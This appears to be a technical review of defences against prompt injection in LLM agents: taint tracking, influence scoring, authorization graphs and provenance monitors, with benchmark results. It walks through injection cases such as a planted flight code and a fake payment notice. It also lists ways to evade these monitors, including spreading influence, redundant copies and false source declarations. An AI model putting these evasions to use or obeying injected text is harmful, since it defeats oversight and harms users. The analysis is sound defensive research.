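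Labels in FIDES don't outlast the run, so they can't follow text through memory into a later one. For example, an agent might save a confidential revenue forecast, retrieve it three days later and put it in a report. The later trace would show only a retrieval from the agent's own memory. NeuroTaint handles this with a graph whose nodes are tool calls, each with its labels and session number. When the agent saves a text, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it, and at the end of the session it saves the whole graph. When the agent retrieves the text, its original labels are restored. NeuroTaint found 28 of 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents, while a baseline modelled on FIDES found 5. This approach works only if the memory store keeps the labels attached, so a program that copies only the text would lose them.

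When the agent makes a sensitive call, NeuroTaint compares its arguments a with every source s that the graph connects to it. The comparison has up to four stages:

| Stage | Score | Match if |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 1 if a random string that NeuroTaint added to s appears in a, otherwise 0 | the score is 1 |
| Shared text | LCS(s, a) / min(length of s, length of a) | at least 0.15 |
| Similar meaning | cosine of the angle between the embeddings of s and a | at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text from memory |
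| Similar fragment | highest cosine between a and any few sentences of s | at least 0.60, with coverage of at least 0.10 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so two paraphrases should have similar embeddings. The last stage is needed because one malicious paragraph hardly changes the embedding of a long web page. LCS stands for "longest common subsequence", but Cai and colleagues probably mean the longest unbroken run of shared text. A true subsequence can skip characters, so a long page would contain most of the letters of almost any short argument in order.

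### A prediction instead of a rerun

If none of these stages finds a match, NeuroTaint tests whether the call would have happened without the source. In the paper's worked example, NeuroTaint replaces a malicious email with neutral text and queries the agent again. But the published prompt gives a judge the original history and a copy in which a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" replaces the source. The judge then decides whether the agent would still make the same call given the copy. NeuroTaint also takes its confidence score directly from the judge's answer. The test is therefore almost certainly a prediction by the judge, not a rerun of the agent on the altered history.

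This leaves the judge exposed in the same way as AgentArmor's graph builder, because the original history contains the injected text, which could include a claim, for instance, that the user had already arranged the payment. Running the agent on the altered history would avoid this problem, as long as no other injected text remained in it.

### What the TaintBench result is worth

The 400 test scenarios make up TaintBench, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built themselves and that covers 20 agent frameworks. They summarize the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) and recall (the share of real flows that the system reports):

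| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Baseline modelled on FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The baseline is very weak. Its F1 score is below the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging all 400 scenarios, and leaving out the four frameworks where it flagged nothing raises its score only to 0.58. FIDES is designed to block actions, but here it served only as a detector of paths from sources to sinks. The baseline missed dozens of flows within a session, all of which the simple join rule would have caught.

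The benchmark also suits NeuroTaint because its categories of real flows match the detector's stages: exact markers, shared strings, similar meaning, fragments and control influence. The team also raised the threshold for similar meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 in the policies for "safe controls". If these are the harmless scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint had an advantage it wouldn't have in deployment, where nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless. Even so, it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the output merely covered the same topic as an untrusted source.

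The systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of flows. Both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu, and on the basic version of InjecAgent, NeuroTaint scored 0.994 and the other system 0.993. The TaintBench result shows that NeuroTaint can trace many flows that a list of tool paths misses, but it is little evidence of how NeuroTaint compares with FIDES as a defence.

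### Weighing the user's request against each tool result

*CausalArmor* replaces the judge with a calculation. When the agent proposes a consequential call Y, such as a payment, the system measures how much each part X of the context C supports it:

Δ(X) = [ log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X) ] / |Y|,

where |Y| is the length of the agent's output in tokens. The system calculates this for the user's request U and for each tool result S, and flags a tool result if

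Δ(S) > Δ(U) − τ.

With the default setting, τ = 0, the system flags any tool result that supports the call more than the user's request does. In the Alex example, suppose the payment call is ten tokens long and has a log-probability of −2 given the whole context, −3 without the user's request and −22 without the email. Dividing each drop by ten gives the request a score of 0.1 and the email a score of 2.0, so the system flags the email.

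After a flag, a language model removes any instructions from the flagged text, the system deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent chooses again instead of having its call blocked. This keeps the disruption from false alarms fairly small, which matters because harmless data from a tool can also score higher than the user's request, as Ahad and colleagues found with their matched cases.

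Deleting the reasoning was necessary. In one run, the landlord's file contained a fake notice that demanded a payment to unlock the full text. The agent repeated the demand in its reasoning and made the payment even though the system had removed the notice from the file. Across all tests, leaving the reasoning in place raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Most commercial services don't provide the probabilities needed for the calculation, so a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, supplies them. It scores the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch. These are the results on AgentDojo with its standard attack:

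| Agent | Attack success, without → with CausalArmor | Utility without attacks | Running time without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times as long |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3% → 0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times as long |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times as long |

The two stronger agents lost six or seven points of utility. PromptArmor, a defence that cleans every tool result, had almost the same attack success rates as CausalArmor. But it completed 8 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks than CausalArmor and took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as an undefended agent. The security therefore seems to come mainly from the cleaning, while the influence scores reduce the delay and the loss of utility by limiting cleaning to suspicious text.

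*CausalArmor* also reduced the attack success rate on DoomArena, where an attacking model watches the conversation and edits a shop's database. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%.

The scoring model isn't asked a question, so a sentence such as "the user requested this" has no verdict to change. An attacker who knew which model did the scoring could still search for text that gets a low score, so the researchers advise operators to keep the model's identity secret. The model that cleans the flagged text is more directly exposed because it has to read the injected instructions. After the cleaning, the published algorithm runs the agent's second choice without another check, so an instruction that survives can still cause harm.

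### Four ways to evade the measurements

The table below covers four ways an attacker might hide a text's influence. CausalArmor removes one source at a time, and NeuroTaint's judge is meant to predict the result of the same test. Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison amounts to removing all untrusted text when there are only two labels.

| Attacker's method | Text matching | Removing one source at a time | Removing all untrusted text | Trained attention reader |
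|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy paraphrase | can miss it | detects it | detects it | probably detects it |
| Influence spread over several sources | can miss it | can miss it | detects it | unknown |
| Redundant copies | detects it | misses it | detects it | detects it |
| No text in the arguments | misses it | detects it | detects it | probably detects it |

None of these methods would get an attack past RTBAS if the labels are correct, because the system hides any untrusted text that its screener misses.

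Paraphrasing weakens text matching because each rewording leaves less to match. NeuroTaint missed 7 of 42 flows in which the agent had reworded the text over several steps. A removal test depends much less on wording because it measures what the agent does. It can also detect an email that only changes which tool the agent chooses. NeuroTaint relies on its judge for these cases and found 37 of 40, but none of the texts was written to mislead the judge.

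CausalArmor and NeuroTaint both start from a tool call, so they have nothing to test if an email causes the agent to skip one. The comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues applies to any output, including a final message that the task is finished. Removing the email should make that message less likely, so the message would keep its untrusted label.

An attacker can exploit CausalArmor's separate scoring of each tool result by spreading the influence across several of them. Suppose the user's request scores 0.4 and each of five malicious emails scores 0.3. The system flags none of the emails, even if removing all five would make the call very unlikely. The CausalArmor paper accepts that a perfect attacker could do this, but argues that it is difficult in ordinary language because an attack usually needs one decisive sentence to trigger the action. Its evidence is a set of AgentDojo attacks that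 unfold over several steps. The argument is plausible but largely untested, because those attacks have standard goals and were not designed to spread influence thinly.

Redundant copies are much easier to produce. Two emails with the same instruction would each score about zero, so CausalArmor would flag neither unless the user's request scored even lower or the operator had set a higher τ. Xu and colleagues proved that removing a single copy has no effect whenever the copies are interchangeable. They also measured how well each method separates used from unused text when content is duplicated, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Removing one text at a time scored 54.0 to 68.8, and Sightline scored 99.0 to 100.0.

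The agent can create a copy itself, as it did when it repeated the landlord's fake notice in its reasoning. CausalArmor deletes such reasoning only after it has flagged a tool result. This reasoning appears to stay in the context during scoring, where it could keep the call likely even after the email is removed and so lower the email's score.

Removing all untrusted text at once works even when the same text appears in several places or the influence is spread across several passages. If text is labeled only as trusted or untrusted, this takes just one extra evaluation. The method requires correct labels on everything derived from the untrusted text, including saved memories and the agent's own reasoning. It doesn't show which source was responsible, or whether the user wanted the agent to rely on that source.

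## Can a second graph built without untrusted text reveal the manipulation?

A graph built without untrusted text can reveal that an agent has done something its user didn't authorize. AuthGraph, the successor to AgentArmor that Wang, Li and Tian presented in May 2026, compares two graphs. The first records what the agent did, and injected text may corrupt it. The second sets out what the user authorized, and a model derives it from only the user's request and the list of tools. In tests, the comparison stopped almost every attack. But it can't show whether injected text misled the model that built the first graph, because the checker ignores the influences inferred by that model.

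### What each graph contains

The record of the run is a graph that Wang, Li and Tian call the injected reasoning graph because its builder reads injected text. It has four types of node. Input nodes hold the user's instructions and are trusted, while observation nodes hold tool results and are untrusted. Decision nodes hold a choice of tool or the value of an argument. Intermediate nodes hold anything the agent worked out along the way, such as a code it picked out of a web page.

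The edges have three types. An EXTRACT edge marks information taken from an observation, a DERIVE edge marks any other reasoning, and INVOKE edges mark a tool call. Every call has the same shape:

{tool name, argument 1, …, argument k} → result.

Because the graph has a fixed shape, ordinary code can extract the calls from it without a model. An early version had nine edge types, but the extra ones didn't improve detection, and merging them into DERIVE roughly halved the cost of building the graph.

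The authorization graph is closer to a checklist. A separate planner model lists the tool calls it expects the task to need, in order. It also gives each security-critical argument a policy for where the value may come from:

| Policy | Permitted source | How the checker tests it |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | the user's own words | a model compares the value with the request |
| `observation_direct` | an exact value, such as an ID or address, in the output of a named tool | a text search, then a model if the search fails |
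| `observation_nl` | something the agent worked out from a named tool's output, such as a summary | a model decides |
| `any` | anywhere | no test |

These policies are only as good as the planner, which was GPT-4o-mini in the tests. The planner is instructed to write a policy for every critical argument of any tool that changes something, and is warned that the checker silently skips any argument without one. Wang, Li and Tian don't describe a program that looks for missing policies.

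### The three checks

The checker steps through the agent's calls and the planned calls side by side, using up to three checks:

1. **Hard block.** If the agent has finished every planned step and then calls a tool that the plan doesn't authorize anywhere, ordinary code blocks the call.
2. **Name check.** If the plan isn't finished and the call doesn't match the next step, a model decides whether the call is a harmless extra step, a sign that the agent skipped a step it didn't need, or suspicious. A tool that the plan authorizes at some other point passes automatically.
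3. **Argument check.** The checker applies the source policies. When a policy requires an exact value, code searches the original output of the named tools and consults a model only if it finds nothing. This search avoids about 60% of the model calls.

### The flight code in the hotel listing

In the main example, a user asks an agent to read a conference invitation from Dr. Chen, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to a calendar. An attacker has added a special offer to a hotel listing that tells the agent to use flight code EVIL-123 and verify it on the attacker's web page. The flight search returns only FL-456 and FL-789. The authorization graph requires the `flight_id` argument of `book_flight` to exactly match a value returned by `search_flights`.

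| Call | In the plan? | Deciding check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_email`, `read_email`, `search_flights`, `search_hotels` | yes | argument check | allow |
| `check_calendar` | no | name check | allow as a useful extra step |
| `fetch_webpage`, with the attacker's address | no | name check | block as suspicious |
| `book_flight`, with EVIL-123 | yes | argument check | block, because the flight search never returned this code |

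A defence that looked only at tool names would allow the booking, since the user asked for a flight. A rule that accepted any value found in a tool's output would also allow it, because EVIL-123 is in the hotel results. The policy catches the booking because it specifies the one tool that may supply flight codes.

Wang, Li and Tian end the example when the text search fails. But they also say that when the search fails, the value goes to a model, whose prompt they print in an appendix. Under that prompt, the model may reject a value only if it can quote, word for word from the authoritative tool's output, an injected instruction that demands the value. Otherwise it must accept the value. It also may not treat a value as suspicious on the grounds that it can't be traced.

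The authoritative tool for EVIL-123 is the flight search, and its output contains no injected instruction. The instruction to use EVIL-123 is in the hotel listing, which the model doesn't see. Without an injected instruction to quote, the model has to accept the code, and the fraudulent booking goes through.

The same prompt wouldn't help much if the attacker had planted the offer in the flight results instead, because the text search would find EVIL-123 there and pass it before any model ran. For exact values, the fallback can catch an injection only when the attacker asks for a value without spelling it the way the agent does.

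The system that Wang, Li and Tian tested was probably stricter than the published prompt. Attack success rose from 1% to 18% when they removed the argument check, so the check must have been blocking many attacks. In one of their case studies, the checker rejected a repository name because it didn't match the user's request, which the published prompt doesn't accept as a reason. But they describe the prompts in the appendix as complete, so anyone who built AuthGraph from the paper could end up with a weaker defence. Blocking the call whenever the text search fails would fix this weakness, but it would also cause false alarms when an agent reformats a date or a phone number.

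### What the first graph adds

The checker reads only the INVOKE edges of the first graph, which list the tools and arguments in order. Wang, Li and Tian exclude the DERIVE and EXTRACT edges from detection because those edges hold the builder's view of what influenced what, which injected text may have corrupted.

This is a sensible precaution, but it weakens the claim that comparing the graphs exposes manipulation. Suppose the hotel listing causes the builder to record the user as the source of EVIL-123. That false edge could get the booking approved in AgentArmor, but it has no effect on AuthGraph's verdict, so it neither hides the attack nor reveals it. AuthGraph handles the builder's exposure to untrusted text mainly by not using what the builder infers.

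The application that runs the agent already has the list of calls and arguments, because it executes them. A plain log could replace the first graph for detection and would be safer, because the builder writes labels of at most 80 characters after reading the injected text and could shorten or misreport an argument. Wang, Li and Tian also warn that the builder's attribution errors may cause false alarms and missed attacks, which seems inconsistent with a checker that ignores its attributions. They never tested the system without the inferred edges. Those edges may still help people investigate an incident, if they know that an attacker may have shaped them.

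Song and colleagues tested AuthGraph using ordinary code to build the first graph, in 18 AgentDojo runs with the model DeepSeek Flash. None of the eight attacks on tool calls succeeded, and the agent completed all eight tasks without an attack and five of the ten under attack. AuthGraph can therefore run without a language model to build the first graph. The security result means little, however, because the same model without any defence resisted a version of the standard attack in all 94 runs of a separate test.

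### Results, ablations and cost

Wang, Li and Tian tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software development and daily life. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed every task in *AgentDyn* so that the agent has to revise its plan as it goes, and they count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. AgentDyn tasks also take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

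| Benchmark and agent | Attack success, without → with AuthGraph | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% | 54% → 58% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% | 43% → 44% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% | 55% → 47% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% | 38% → 31% |

AuthGraph's AgentDojo results are about as good as any in this field. Its attack success rate with GPT-4o is lower than AgentArmor's 3%, but the two papers used separate runs, and Wang, Li and Tian didn't include AgentArmor in their comparison. They did include SecAlign, a model retrained to prefer its user's instructions. SecAlign matched AuthGraph's 76% utility, had an attack success rate of 2%, and completed far more tasks under attack than AuthGraph did (74%).

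On AgentDyn, the defence reduced utility by two points for GPT-4o but by 13 for GPT-4o-mini. Under attack, both agents completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it.

The team also removed one check at a time on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attack success rose from 1% to 12% without the hard block, to 21% without the name check and to 18% without the argument check, while utility barely changed. The three rises total 48 percentage points, but the full system cut attack success by only 39. That shouldn't happen if the checks work independently, because each rise would count only the attacks that the missing check alone would have caught, and no attack would be counted twice. Removing one check may have disabled part of another, or the results may vary between runs. The ablations are good evidence that every check matters, but they don't measure how much each one contributes.

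AuthGraph increased the average time per task from 5.32 to 9.93 seconds and the number of tokens from 11,200 to 47,400. Planning took 2.20 seconds, checking 1.33 and building the first graph 1.12. According to the figures in the two papers, AuthGraph takes half as long as AgentArmor but uses about two and a half times as many tokens. Much of the time saved comes from building the graph, which took AgentArmor about 14.5 seconds.

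### How far the immunity extends

Wang, Li and Tian claim that an attacker has "zero channel capacity" to influence the authorization graph. The planner never receives the injected text, so its graph can't depend on that text, however vulnerable the planner is to injection. This is a much stronger guarantee than any test result. But it covers only the initial plan, and it holds only if the attacker has no influence over the tool catalogue.

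*When the Manual Lies* (2026) examines attacks that place a malicious instruction in an otherwise ordinary tool description. An agent that plans from such descriptions can mistake the instruction for a necessary part of the job. AuthGraph's planner also works from tool descriptions, so a poisoned one could put the attacker's call into the authorization graph, and the checker would then treat that call as authorized. Wang, Li and Tian exclude this attack by assuming that attackers can't change tool definitions. That assumption is reasonable for a company's own tools, but much less so for tools from outside parties.

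Replanning also exposes the planner to observations. If a user asks an agent to check the inbox and reply to urgent emails, the replies needed depend on the emails' contents. The planner therefore marks a step for replanning and lists the tools that later steps may use. When the run reaches that step, the planner reads the emails and writes a further plan.

Code verifies that the new plan uses only the listed tools, so an email still can't add a bank transfer to a task about replies. But the planner also writes new source policies, and its input now includes untrusted text. A malicious email could cause it to accept a recipient's address from that email, or to set the policy to `any`. Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may exploit the listed tools. They also credit replanning for AuthGraph's utility on AgentDyn, so the feature that makes the system practical for open-ended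 tasks also removes the planner's isolation from untrusted text. None of their ablations measures the resulting risk.

Finally, only the hard block and the text search work without a model. The name check and the argument check both consult a model that may read untrusted text. The name check doesn't see tool outputs, but its prompt lists the agent's earlier calls, whose arguments may contain the attacker's words. The argument check reads tool outputs directly. In one case study, a product review contains an instruction for a shopping agent to change the user's account password. Wang, Li and Tian describe attacks of this kind, which need a tool unrelated to the task, as "deterministically caught", but the verdict they quote is a model's written explanation.

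### IPIGuard makes the agent follow the plan

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) also builds its plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. It requires the agent to follow the plan, as CaMeL does, rather than comparing the plan with the run afterwards. The plan is a graph of tool calls, whereas CaMeL's is a program.

Each node in this tool dependency graph is a call with its arguments, and an edge from one call to another means the second needs the first one's result. The planner marks any argument that depends on an earlier result as unknown. The agent then runs each call after the calls it depends on, and a model fills in any unknown arguments just before the call.

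A completely fixed graph would block many legitimate tasks, so IPIGuard lets the agent add calls that only read information. Calls that change something must have been in the original graph. A difficulty remains when the attack needs the same tool as the user's task. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay for an order, and injected text contains an instruction to transfer money to another account. The payment call is already in the graph, so the attacker only needs to change its arguments.

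IPIGuard tells the model that fills in the arguments to turn any instruction it finds in the tool results into a separate new tool call. The system doesn't run that call but returns a fake success message. The model then treats the instruction as completed and fills in the real payment as the user intended.

IPIGuard would handle the two parts of the EVIL-123 attack differently from AuthGraph. Its graph has an edge from the flight search to the booking, but IPIGuard doesn't check that the code came from that search. If the model also sees the hotel listing, the defence depends on the model diverting the offer into a fake booking. IPIGuard would probably allow the visit to the attacker's page, because reading a page changes nothing. An and colleagues consider such visits harmless and note that AgentDojo counts some of them as successful attacks. But a web request can carry private data in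 the address, so a call that only reads can still leak information.

Over four standard attacks with GPT-4o-mini, IPIGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 13.16% to 0.69%, and utility without attacks fell only from 68.04% to 67.01%. It roughly doubled the running time, from 7.13 to 13.88 seconds. An and colleagues also tested its parts separately, using the strongest of the four attacks, which succeeded 27.19% of the time with no defence:

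| Version of IPIGuard | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed graph only | 3.18% | 52.58% |
| With extra read-only calls | 4.77% | 64.95% |
| With fake calls | 0.32% | 51.55% |
| With both | 0.64% | 69.07% |

The fixed graph provides most of the protection. The extra read-only calls recover the lost utility. The fake calls stop most of the remaining attacks, but using them relies on a model recognizing an instruction when it reads one.

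### Who is responsible for delegated instructions?

A planner needs to see the data to know what it should contain. *PlanGuard* (2026), another defence with an isolated planner, therefore has a limitation. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the planner can confirm that a payment is expected but can't verify the details. The problem is worse when the user also lets the document determine which action to take.

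An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests, for example asking an agent to read a to-do list and pay the bills on it. Once the user has authorized the agent to act on outside content, an injected instruction looks like part of the user's goal. IPIGuard therefore doesn't let the agent make those payments, so it fails at some legitimate tasks.

AuthGraph allows delegation, but Wang, Li and Tian hold the user responsible for the consequences. They base this on a distinction from access control. Under discretionary control, the owner of a resource decides whom to trust with it, while under mandatory control the system enforces rules that the owner can't waive. In their view, a user who tells an agent to take an address from a file has made a discretionary choice. If someone has tampered with the file, the harm comes from that choice, and the agent hasn't exceeded its authority.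 A defence that intervened would overrule the user and also block every legitimate task of the same kind.

They also argue that AuthGraph cannot catch these attacks, because the honest and attacked runs look identical to it, as with the altered invitation to Alice.

For these reasons they left the two missed attacks, found in 60 samples, out of the published results. If the 2% attack success rate covers all 560 attack cases, including the two would add less than half a percentage point. If it covers only the 60 samples, including them would add about three points and more than double the rate.

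The argument about identical runs is correct, but it describes a limit of AuthGraph. Another defence could use information that AuthGraph ignores, such as who wrote the document.

The argument from discretion also assumes that trusting a source means trusting everyone who can write to it. Li and colleagues put injections only where an outsider could plausibly place them, such as an advertising banner on a web page. A user who tells an agent to follow a shop's checkout instructions trusts the shop, but hasn't agreed to let its advertisers instruct the agent. AuthGraph can't distinguish the shop from its advertisers because its policies name tools, and the same tool returns both the instructions and the banner.

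Delegation is also too common to treat as an exception. Wang, Li and Tian themselves find it in about 40% of AgentDyn tasks. Every AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, and Li and colleagues cite a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. An agent that ignored all such instructions would be of little use. *AutoDojo* describes delegated tasks as typical of how people use agents, since users seldom specify every action and detail. Users also need protection most in these tasks. On AgentDojo with an undefended GPT-4o-mini, standard attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user had left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request.

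Wang, Li and Tian can fairly say that AuthGraph doesn't cover these cases. Excluding them from the attack success rate is harder to defend, because the user who invites an attacker to a private repository is harmed no matter who is to blame. They could have let readers decide by publishing the rate both with and without these cases.

Other designs protect some delegated tasks by identifying who wrote the text. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a model read only trusted input and choose which sources may supply each sensitive argument. Attackers can't forge these sources, which include a verified sender's address and the platform's record of the user's orders. Code then blocks any call whose protected values don't appear in an accepted source, with no model as a fallback. If the user says to follow Alice's email, a stranger's message signed "Alice" doesn't count. Like AuthGraph, ROPE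 assumes that tool descriptions are clean, and it can't help if an attacker has taken over Alice's account.

Even a verified sender may ask for more than the user agreed to. In an example from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Alice has told her assistant to book whatever meetings Bob requests. After five ordinary bookings, Bob asks the assistant to forward a confidential revenue presentation to his personal email address. Alice delegated only scheduling, so the assistant should ask her before forwarding it. AuthGraph can enforce part of this limit by leaving the forwarding tool out of the plan. This is harder when the permitted and forbidden actions use the same tool, because AuthGraph then has to infer which decisions Alice meant to leave to Bob.

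## Can the software around the agent record provenance so that less has to be inferred?

The software that runs an agent's tools can record only part of the provenance. It can log which call returned which text and which values each later call received, but not which text led the model to choose a call, because that choice happens inside the model. Three systems published in 2026 are designed to rely less on inference than AgentArmor does, but their most important links still come from the agent's own account of what it did or from a list that someone has to supply.

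### Logged, inferred and declared links

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in agents by Wang and colleagues, classifies the links in a provenance graph by how they were created. The software records a logged link as the agent runs, and anyone with the log can reproduce it. A model or a person adds an inferred link later by judging the trace. A declared link is the agent's own report, such as a citation beside an answer.

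Suppose an agent reads an invoice and then pays it. The software can log that `fetch_email` returned the invoice and that `pay` ran with an amount of 120. The link between the two is inferred if a second model identifies the invoice as the cause of the payment, and declared if the agent itself identifies the invoice as the source of the amount. AgentArmor combines logged calls and outputs with inferred causes.

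Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest, since an agent can cite a passage it never used. They put links taken from an agent's stated reasoning in the same category.

More detailed logs don't solve this, because showing that an action depended on a text requires rerunning the agent without the text or testing the text's influence some other way. The exception is a step that the software itself starts in response to an event, because the software can record which event triggered it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders of auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on annotation and the ability to replay runs. A token-by-token log would use more of that budget without revealing any more dependences.

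They use the term trace assurance for a separate property, the protection of the record against later changes. An ordinary log has no such protection. Later changes to a tamper-evident log can be detected, and an attested log includes proof that an outside party can check. None of the system descriptions they compared established either kind of protection. That may not matter to a developer debugging an agent, but an auditor has to trust an operator who could have edited the log. Assurance also doesn't make the links accurate, because a signed trace can still contain wrong links.

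### Agent-Sentry asks the agent for its sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent name its sources. The software adds two required fields for every tool argument. One lists the value's sources, which can be the user's prompt or any earlier call, and the other records whether the agent copied, derived or generated the value. The agent fills in both fields when it requests a call, and the software removes them before the tool runs. An edge then connects each named source to the new call.

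Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the supplier who emailed this week. The agent takes the amount from the email and the account number from a page linked in it:

```
1  read_email(sender)     sender  ← user's prompt
2  fetch_page(url)        url     ← call 1
3  pay(account, amount)   account ← call 2,  amount ← call 1
```

From this graph, the software calculates how many untrusted retrievals in a row lie behind each value. The depth of an argument is the highest value of d(c) among its sources c, where

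d(c) = 0 if c is not an untrusted retrieval, and
d(c) = 1 + the greatest depth among c's own arguments if it is.

The sender came from the user, so its depth is 0. The amount and the link came from the email, so their depth is 1 + 0 = 1. The account number came from the page, so its depth is 1 + 1 = 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the signature of an injection that has passed through several untrusted sources. An honest supplier could produce the same depth, so their classifier weighs it together with 16 other features.

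The count stops at any call that isn't an untrusted retrieval, so if the agent had run the page through a formatting tool before paying, the account number's depth would have dropped to 0.

### Who vouches for the source lists

If the agent names a source that doesn't exist, the software marks it as unknown and treats it as hostile. This is safer than trusting an unexplained value by default, but it doesn't help when the agent names a real but wrong source. A hijacked agent could attribute the attacker's account number to the user's prompt, which exists and is trusted.

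The software catches some dependencies that the agent doesn't declare by searching every earlier untrusted output for each argument's value. If a call includes an account number copied from a web page, the software treats the call as depending on untrusted data, whatever the agent declares. The search requires an exact match and ignores values shorter than three characters, so it would miss a payment of 10. It also can't detect dependencies for a call that takes no arguments, because there is no value to search for.

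The source lists therefore come from a model, and the software can check only some of them. Sequeira and colleagues base their security claim on these lists. They argue that an attacker controls the wording of an injection but not where the resulting value came from, and they call the classifier "injection-immune at the point of decision". The attacker can't change a value's true origin, but most of the classifier's information about origins comes from declarations by an agent that has read the injection. They concede in their discussion that attacker-influenced sources can mislead the classifier.

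The classifier allows a call, blocks it, or passes it to a second layer if uncertain. The second layer allows the call if its sensitive values are familiar from harmless runs and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, a language model decides. For example, an injection tells the agent to email Lily, whom the user sometimes emails for legitimate reasons. A list of approved addresses would have to allow both the injected email and the legitimate ones, or block them all. Agent-Sentry detects that the address in the injected call came from a tool's output, so it sends the call to the language model, which blocks it.

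Sequeira and colleagues tested two versions, one with a trained classifier and one that combines eleven hand-written tests into rules. Each cell below gives the share of harmless runs allowed, then the share of successful attacks blocked:

| Test | Trained classifier | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, on held-out runs | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, after fitting on their own benchmark | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
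| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, on held-out runs | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, on the runs used for fitting | not reported | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The held-out results are a better guide to deployment than the paper's headline figures, which come from the last row, where the system had already seen the test runs. Sequeira and colleagues defend using those figures as a fair comparison with CaMeL and Progent, whose policies also reflect knowledge of the whole benchmark. Much of the drop on AgentDojo and AgentDyn comes from delegation, which gives a legitimate value the same declared source as an injected one.

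On the team's own benchmark, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about as good as the full system. The graph's main measurable benefit there was that only 3.1% of actions went to the judge, which reads untrusted text. This cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. The judge's performance when used alone depended heavily on its prompt. With an untuned prompt, it allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

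The blocking rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% across three wordings of the injections. All three were standard templates, and none included instructions on what the agent should write in the source fields.

### Three cases that a simple source check misses

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools and can follow text through a formatting tool. It records every call in a graph and gives each call the lowest trust level among all the data it depends on. Chinaei compared the monitor with a simple check that accepts any argument value found earlier in the call history.

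In one case, an untrusted email contains a request for a $50,000 transfer. The agent passes the text through `format_response` and tries to email the result to the finance department. The simple check finds the text in the formatting tool's output and accepts it. The monitor follows the graph back through both calls to the original email and blocks the message. The join rule in FIDES would also have kept the low label.

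In another case, a contact record has a trusted name and an email address that an outsider supplied. The simple check treats the record as a single item, so it accepts the address. The monitor gives each field its own label and blocks a message to that address.

The remaining case gives the paper its title. An injection tells the agent to read the password file `/etc/shadow`, and the monitor blocks the call. The agent then tries to send an email saying that the file exists. Ordinary taint tracking misses this because no data from the file reached the agent. But a blocked call can itself reveal information, just as each blocked attempt in CaMeL can leak one bit. The monitor therefore records the blocked read, links it to the email call that follows, and blocks that call too.

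This example doesn't demonstrate the leak very well, because a refusal can reveal a secret only if it depends on the secret. The monitor refuses the path because it matches a pattern, before any software looks for the file, so the agent would get the same refusal if the file didn't exist.

### Where the monitor's edges come from

| Edge | How the monitor obtains it |
|---|---|
| From a call to its output | It logs the output when the tool returns |
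| From a field to its record | Code splits the record, and the developer who installs the monitor chooses any special labels |
| From earlier data to a later call | The algorithm receives a list of the data the call used |
| From a refused call to the next call | It adds the edge automatically because of their order |

To trace the transfer request, the monitor needs a record that the email went into the formatting call and that the formatted text went into the message. The published algorithm takes these links as an input, and Chinaei doesn't explain who would supply them for a real agent. Code could match values, the agent could declare its sources, or the monitor could treat each call as using everything in the context. The first two methods can miss influence, and the third marks too much data as tainted.

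As printed, the field edges run from the field to the record, so tracing backwards from a field never reaches the call that produced it. If a formatting tool returned the attacker's text as one field of a trusted record, the text could lose its low trust level.

The edge from a refusal to the next call is based only on timing, which doesn't count as evidence of dependence in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Chinaei acknowledges that this rule can block a harmless call that follows a refusal and can miss a leak that comes several calls later. If followed literally, the published algorithm would also block every call after the first refusal, because it records each blocked call as a new refusal and links that refusal to the next call. The code may contain a limit that the published algorithm leaves out.

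The test was very small. Chinaei wrote the three attacks by hand, used no language model to choose the calls, and didn't measure how often the monitor blocks harmless work. The monitor stopped all three attacks, while the simple check stopped none, and each decision took less than a millisecond. The graph can therefore represent these attacks if it receives the right edges.

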